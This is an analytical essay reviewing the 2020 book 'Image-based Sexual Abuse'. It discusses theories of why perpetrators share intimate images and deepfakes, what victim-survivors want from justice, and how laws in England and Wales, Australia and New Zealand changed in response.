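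**Male peer support theory**, from the criminologists Walter DeKeseredy and Martin Schwartz, describes how male friends encourage one another to abuse women and make the abuse seem normal. The authors connect this theory with the observation that a man's friends could always see his job, money and build but had to take his word about his sex life. A nude photograph gives them evidence, so it works as a kind of currency.

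None of this explains how a particular person gets past his own conscience. For that, the authors turn to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who described ways people switch off the self-criticism that would normally stop them.

| Bandura's mechanism | How the authors apply it |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | In an anonymous group, nobody feels personally answerable |
| Displacement of responsibility | Users pass responsibility to site operators who allow or encourage trading |
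| Moral justification | Perpetrators defend the act as humour, free speech or deserved punishment |
| Euphemistic labelling | Words such as "nudes" hide the harm |
| Distortion of consequences | Perpetrators disregard the harm, and weak laws make this easier |
| Dehumanisation | Insults reduce the woman to something less than a person |
| Attribution of blame | Perpetrators blame her for having made the picture |

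An eighth mechanism, advantageous comparison, means measuring one's conduct against something worse. The authors list it without applying it to images.

They then combine Bandura's ideas with those of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. For Bourdieu, a *field* is an arena in which people compete for money, connections and prestige, and *habitus* is the set of perceptions and habits they absorb by living in it. The authors propose that Bandura's mechanisms are often habits of this kind, which a man picks up from the men around him and uses without thinking about it.

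The two ideas are not fully compatible. Bandura describes people who suppress an objection they would otherwise feel, which does not apply to a man whose habitus never included that objection. Both kinds of perpetrator probably exist, and they should behave differently because only the first has a reason to hide what he does.

The authors point to a culture of voyeurism to explain why anyone wants these pictures when so much pornography is free. They argue that reality television, social media and amateur pornography have led audiences to value what seems unguarded and real, and that a picture its subject never meant strangers to see seems more real than a performance. On one mainstream pornography site, Henry and Flynn counted 17,358 videos in a category for "revenge porn" and 15,965 in one for hidden cameras. These counts show demand for the theme, but they cannot show how many viewers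 want genuine footage, because some of the videos were staged.

### A picture in a group chat

Suppose a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photograph and he posts it in a chat with four friends. In terms of routine activities theory, he already has the picture on his phone, she is not in the chat, and only the friends could act as guardians. According to male peer support theory, he gains their admiration. He calls it a joke, and if anyone hesitates he can point out that she took the picture herself. If the others have posted pictures too, it may not occur to him that he needed her permission. His friends are interested because they know her and were never supposed to see the picture.

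Louis, a perpetrator whom Flynn et al. interviewed in Australia in 2024, described almost exactly this. He called the pictures he shared a trophy and said that his friends responded with high fives. Strain and *ressentiment* do not help explain a case like his, because he was not bitter about anything. Henry et al. accept that some of their theories will not apply to every act.

This flexibility makes the account hard to test. It can attribute revenge to *ressentiment*, joking to moral justification, showing off to peer support and a complete lack of guilt to habitus. Because it can explain every outcome, it may not rule any out, so each part needs to be tested separately.

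If peer support matters, men whose friends approve of abuse should be more likely to commit it later. Powell and colleagues cite a study by Thompson and Morrison in which peer approval of forced sex was among the predictors of young men's sexual coercion through technology. This supports the theory, although such coercion is not quite the same as image-based sexual abuse. The theory would be doubtful if studies that followed men over time found that friends' attitudes made no difference, or if changing those attitudes did not change the amount of abuse.

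The evidence gives less support to the authors' central claim about gender hierarchy. Men admitted sharing images about twice as often as women did, as the authors would expect. But women made up 39% of all the people who admitted abuse, and a theory about men's friendships cannot explain the women's behaviour. Men and women also did not differ significantly in whether they had shared pictures of women or of men. They differed only in taking images, where men more often targeted women and women more often targeted men.

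The chapter also gives little attention to personality, and Henry et al. say in a note that they do not explore individual pathology in detail. Parton and Rogers report several studies that link willingness to commit the abuse with psychopathy, manipulativeness or sadism. An ecological model can include such traits, but without them it cannot explain why only some members of the same group chat post pictures.

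### Deepfakes then and now

The chapter cites a 2019 count by the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, which found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and those showed only women, mostly actors and musicians. The authors explain the appeal of these videos through *ressentiment*. They argue that men who have failed to gain power over women in their own lives use the fakes to possess famous women they will never meet.

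The taste for the "real" does not explain the appeal of fake pictures as easily. The authors draw on research into reality television, whose audiences enjoy being unsure what is genuine. But if realism explains the appeal of both real and doubtful pictures, it is hard to imagine a popular picture that would count against the idea.

Ordinary people were already targets of digitally altered sexual images in 2019. Flynn et al. note that about 8% of respondents to that year's survey admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such an image, and that over 14% said someone had done this to them. In 2024 they interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims of deepfake abuse. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and seven had also used unaltered images to abuse people.

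Some of these cases fit the chapter's account of bitterness. Jesse sent fake images of a former lover to workplace chat groups and to another group that included her adult daughter. Eugene put fakes of his ex-boyfriend on dating apps because the man had cheated on him. Eugene avoided any picture that others could trace back to him, so he evidently knew he had something to hide. Other cases fit the chapter's account of peer support. Luca made fakes of male friends for bachelor parties, and Idris made one of a friend whom others were teasing for "acting a bit gay". The targets were men, but the joke relied on the ideas about masculinity that the book describes.

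The chapter's explanation of deepfakes does not obviously account for two motives, curiosity and extortion. Several perpetrators said they were curious about what the technology could do, and Nova described a "buzz" at being able to make a deepfake. Louis said his real pictures showed his friends whom he had slept with, while his fakes showed them his skill. The evidence of curiosity is especially informative because Flynn et al. drew some of their interview codes from the theory of male peer support, so they were more likely to find peer support than a motive the theory does not predict. Four victims described extortion by someone they had met online, who demanded money.

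Perpetrators also stressed how easy the tools were to use, and one made his images with a website he had found through an ordinary search. That supports the routine activities part of the theory, since less determined people will act when it takes almost no effort. Flynn et al. found that perpetrators commonly minimised the harm they had done, even when they understood that deepfake abuse in general is harmful. This is close to what one would expect from Bandura's mechanisms.

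All ten perpetrators had both made and shared their fakes. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about people who make deepfakes of celebrities but don't share them, the group that the chapter's idea of possession fits best.

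## What justice would require, and how the book was received

Few of the people the team interviewed saw a perpetrator convicted, and many wanted other things more than a conviction. In *Seeking Justice for Victim-Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, the book's seventh chapter, Rackley, Henry and colleagues describe four ideas of justice: criminal punishment, enforcement, recognition and reclaiming control. They conclude that the criminal process commonly denies victim-survivors justice at every stage. The team's companion papers describe the cases behind this conclusion.

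### What victim-survivors wanted

In all three countries, the first priority was getting the pictures taken down. Lucy's former boyfriend had put pictures of her on pornographic websites. She told McGlynn and colleagues that she wanted the websites stopped from publishing them, because she could not live normally while the pictures kept reappearing. She said she would not be that bothered about seeing him in prison.

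Others wanted the perpetrator to admit what he had done. Sofia would have liked an apology and confirmation that he had deleted everything. Danielle wanted mediation so she could tell him how awful he had made her feel.

Kimberly arranged something like this for herself. Her boyfriend had photographed her naked while she slept. She never seriously considered going to the police, partly because he was about 20 and she doubted it was worth ruining so much for him. Two or three years later she sent him a message explaining what he had done to her and forgiving him. He replied within minutes and admitted it was wrong, and she described sending the message as a release. The team thinks some victim-survivors would welcome help with such an exchange but urges great caution. If the pictures were part of a controlling relationship, contact could give the perpetrator another chance to control the victim-survivor.

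In *‘Devastating, like it broke me’*, Henry, Gavey and colleagues (2023) report similar findings from the New Zealand interviews. Few of the 25 participants had formally reported the abuse to the police. The participants had different ideas of justice, but all of them wanted someone to recognise the harm.

### What they met instead

Most of the British victim-survivors who dealt with the police were dissatisfied. The officer who took Heather's statement said she guessed Heather had learnt her lesson, and that night Heather asked a friend to come over because she feared she would harm herself. Lucy's officer said that there were no resources for such cases and that she herself knew nothing about technology. Very few perpetrators were convicted, and none under the offence that Parliament had created for sharing sexual images.

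In roughly half of the cases that reached the police, officers acted informally, by warning the perpetrator or asking him to remove the pictures. This could work quickly. An officer telephoned the man who had posted fake pornography of Sarah and threatened to have his computers searched. Sarah thought the threat was a bluff, but the pictures came down within about 20 minutes. She later felt angry that the man had no record of any kind.

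The sample was small and self-selected, but a separate study, *Image-based Sexual Abuse: Legislative and Policing Responses*, found similar problems. It drew on 28 interviews with victims, stakeholders and criminal justice staff in England and Wales, and attributed the problems to both the limits of the law and police failure to respect victims' rights.

Websites' removal procedures were often slow and complicated, and success sometimes depended on knowing someone at the company. Victim-survivors usually had to search for the pictures themselves to report them, which meant looking at them repeatedly. One support worker described finding a picture on three websites and then running a reverse image search that returned ten pages of results.

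Employers' responses varied widely. Frances's employer believed her at once and dismissed the colleague who had shared her pictures. Stephen's employer rejected his requests for support, and Margaret said hers rewarded the perpetrator. McGlynn and colleagues want national guidance for employers and schools, like the existing guidance on domestic abuse and the workplace.

### The case for a law based on consent

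In 2019 the law of England and Wales applied a different test to each kind of abuse. Sharing a private sexual image was a crime only if the perpetrator intended to cause distress. Secretly photographing someone in a gym changing room was a crime only if the perpetrator did it for sexual gratification. Upskirting was a crime if the perpetrator did it either for sexual gratification or to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. Most of the victim-survivors had experienced more than one form of abuse, so a single course of conduct could fall under several of these rules or none of them.

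McGlynn and colleagues therefore recommended one comprehensive criminal law against taking, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, including fakes. The prosecution would have to prove that the victim did not consent, and the perpetrator's motive would not matter.

Their practical reason is that motives are hard to prove and easy to deny. Julia's former partner used her pictures to set up a false profile on a pornographic website, where he encouraged men to rape her. The police told her they did not have enough evidence that he meant to distress her, because they believed he never wanted her to find out.

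McGlynn (2021), in *Justice (Sexual Offences and Trafficking Victims) Bill*, a submission to a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly, adds a reason of principle. Criminal courts normally decide guilt by whether someone meant to do an act, and consider their reasons at sentencing. By her count, about three-quarters of the offences in England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 require no particular motive. She also points to a schoolboy in Northern Ireland who photographed up the skirts of two teachers and said in his defence that it was a prank. The new upskirting offence proposed in response to such cases would probably not have covered what he did.

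The British government had defended a motive test for upskirting in England by saying that anyone who took such a picture for a laugh had very probably also intended to humiliate the victim. McGlynn replied that this was not reassuring enough for women. And if the test excludes almost nobody, as the government's argument implies, there is little reason to make prosecutors prove motive.

The team wanted a separate offence of threatening to share intimate images because without one the police often could not act until the images had been shared. One support worker said officers told victims to come back if that happened.

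The case for anonymity rests on the experiences of people who lacked it. Newspapers named one woman after a court case, and she told a support worker that being named was worse than the crime. Lucy said she would not report again without anonymity, even if the police promised to be sympathetic. Classing the abuse as a sexual offence would make anonymity automatic. It would also let the police seek a sexual harm prevention order, which one officer had been unable to get against a man he considered high risk.

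A law based only on consent could be too broad, since it would cover a teenager who shows one friend a picture. The 2019 recommendation to criminalise "all forms" is also in tension with McGlynn and Rackley's earlier view that some of the abuse need not be a crime.

McGlynn does draw limits elsewhere. In her Northern Ireland submission, she disagreed with the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, about photographs taken down a woman's top. The Commission's proposal would have covered a picture taken from a balcony of a woman whose underwear or breasts were partly visible. McGlynn would cover only pictures that expose the breasts in a way the woman did not choose. Ireland's 2020 statute has a different kind of limit: it applies whatever the motive, but only if the recording or sharing seriously interferes with the person's peace and privacy or causes alarm, distress or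 harm.

### A joke among friends, before and after 2023

Suppose a man shares a nude picture of his former girlfriend with his friends to make them laugh. Under the law of England and Wales in 2020, this met two parts of the sharing offence, because the picture was private and sexual and she had not agreed to him sharing it. But the offence also required an intention to distress her, and he only wanted to amuse his friends. McGlynn and colleagues list sharing for "a laugh" among the cases that the offence did not cover. A prosecutor would have needed evidence such as a message saying he was doing it to hurt her. A court in Scotland could have convicted him, because recklessness about causing distress was enough there.

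The law changed in 2023. According to McGlynn's *Image-Based Abuse*, from about the start of 2025, sharing an intimate image without consent became a crime whatever the motive, and complainants gained anonymity. Chayn complained in June 2026 that British law still protected only nude or sexually explicit images, but this picture is one of those. On these accounts, the man would be committing an offence today even if he shared it as a joke, and his former girlfriend could report him without the press naming her.

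| | England and Wales, mid-2020 | After the changes of 2021 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a nude picture for a laugh | Outside the sharing offence | An offence |
| Threatening to share one | No specific offence | An offence since 2021 |
| Sharing a sexual deepfake | Outside the sharing offence | An offence |
| Creating a sexual deepfake | No specific offence | Still not an offence in early 2025 |
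| Anonymity for complainants | Not automatic | Granted |

McGlynn says the 2023 reform also covered taking images. But she later helped Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, draft a bill against taking, creating and soliciting such images, so the reform evidently did not cover every case of taking them. She also notes that the law did not cover sex workers' images shared without their consent.

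These changes match much of what the team asked for, but that does not show that the book caused them. McGlynn traces them to the Law Commission's recommendations, which she says drew on her work with Rackley in 2016 and 2017. The government had promised the Commission's review during the 2019 debates on upskirting, before the book came out.

### Australia and New Zealand

New South Wales makes it an offence to intentionally record an intimate image of someone without their consent, if the person recording knows there is no consent or is reckless about whether there is. McGlynn offered this law to Northern Ireland as a model because it requires no motive. She also reports that an Australian Senate inquiry, relying on her evidence, recommended that the states review their laws on creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

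New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 made it a crime to post a harmful digital communication, punishable by up to two years in prison. Henry and colleagues criticise it for omitting threats and digitally altered images, and for requiring a level of harm that many cases did not meet. A bill proposed in 2020, still before Parliament when they wrote, would have brought what they call "some welcome changes". These descriptions of the two countries date from between 2021 and early 2025, so they are not a reliable guide to the law on deepfakes there in late 2026.

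### Help outside the criminal courts

In a civil claim, the victim decides whether to continue, whereas the police and prosecutors take over a criminal case. Lawyers told the team that nearly all such civil claims were easy to win, and that a settlement could include a statement read in open court in which the perpetrator admitted what he had done. But many victim-survivors cannot afford to sue, and many perpetrators could not pay damages. Websites could pay, but some belong to chains of offshore companies that are hard to trace.

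McGlynn and colleagues want the government to extend civil legal aid to all forms of image-based sexual abuse. McGlynn also asked Parliament in 2024 for civil measures that would let people such as Lucy have images deleted without needing a criminal conviction first.

The British companion report also proposes an Office for Online Safety that would fund counselling and legal advocacy and could order websites to remove images. Government, and perhaps industry, would pay for it. Its models are Australia's eSafety Commissioner, New Zealand's Netsafe and a South Korean centre for victims of online sexual abuse. The report proposes a new body because charities such as the Revenge Porn Helpline did this work well but could not keep up with demand. Counselling was also scarce. Anna waited a year for it, then paid for it herself and got into financial difficulty.

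*Image-Based Sexual Abuse* looks to education and the platforms for prevention. It calls for programmes that challenge sexist norms, place responsibility on perpetrators, and teach bystanders to report images and object when others blame the victim. The programmes should be based on affirmative consent, which requires a clear yes rather than the absence of a no. Heather gave a simpler reason for education. She said the people sharing her picture thought it was cool and did not realise what it did to her.

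Better knowledge of the harm may help with people like that, but the survey's findings on attitudes suggest that lessons about asking permission are needed more. The interviews show why victim-survivors want education, but not whether any particular programme reduces the abuse. Testing that would require comparing people who took part with similar people who did not.

### Should criminal law come first?

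Some feminists object to any reliance on criminal law because police and courts apply it unevenly, victims lose control of their cases, and a prosecution does not remove the images. The team's interviews give this objection considerable support. If most victim-survivors want removal, recognition and help, it seems sensible to fund those before more prosecutions.

In *Justice for intimate image abuse victim-survivors*, the British charity Glitch proposes a government-funded redress scheme outside the criminal system. The scheme would provide compensation and meet immediate and long-term needs. Glitch accepts that images have to come down before redress can begin to work. A review that preceded the proposal recommended public education, mental health support and services suited to groups that face barriers to getting help. Glitch presents the scheme as part of a broader system and does not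 say that it must come before criminal law.

McGlynn and Johnson answered the feminist critics in their 2021 book on cyberflashing, the sending of penis images to people who have not agreed to receive them. They accept that law reform can distract from other work and reinforce disadvantage. But they argue that legislators were already rewriting the law, and that if feminists took no part, the new offences might ignore women's experiences. The wider team also says that criminal law need not be the first response or the best one.

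This is a good argument for taking part when a legislature drafts a bill, but it does not settle how to divide a limited budget between detectives and people who get pictures removed.

The threat of prosecution can itself get images removed, so the choice between prosecution and removal is less stark than it looks. Sarah's pictures came down after a phone call from a police officer. In April 2024 the British government announced plans to criminalise the creation of sexual deepfakes, and McGlynn reports that the largest website for them blocked British users almost immediately, before any law had passed. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that a removal service would work better if a clear criminal offence backed it, and that the offence can be useful even when nobody goes to court. The money should still go first to removal and support, since victim-survivors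 most often asked for those and could not get them.

### Reviews, policy and later research

Taibat Hussain reviewed *Image-based Sexual Abuse* in the *British Journal of Social Work* in June 2024.

Routledge's page for *Image-based Sexual Abuse* carries two endorsements. Walter DeKeseredy calls the book "destined to become a classic piece of scholarship", and Jan Jordan of Victoria University of Wellington calls its account compelling. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are not independent assessments. DeKeseredy also helped develop the theory of male peer support that the book's fifth chapter relies on. He praises the book for advancing the study of how men use technology to abuse women, but does not mention the many male victims in its survey.

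The clearest use of the book in policymaking is McGlynn's 2021 submission in Northern Ireland. She cited the interviews and the book's figure for how many people had experienced threats to share their images to argue that such threats should be a crime. She also wrote that a third of images created without consent were digitally altered, and attributed this figure to interviews, although it comes from the survey.

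McGlynn reports that the Assembly's committee called her evidence compelling and recommended a stronger upskirting offence and a new one on cyberflashing, and that the resulting laws took effect at the end of 2022. She had cited the book on other points, so her submission shows that she presented its figures to legislators, but not that the figures changed the law.

Henry and colleagues' New Zealand paper uses the book's definition and its account of the continuum of sexual violence. *Image-based sexual abuse and bystander intervention* (Flynn, Cama and Scott, 2025) examines what helps bystanders to step in and what stops them, a subject the book raised in its chapter on prevention. Both works share authors with the 2020 book, so they are evidence of a continuing research programme more than of influence on other scholars.
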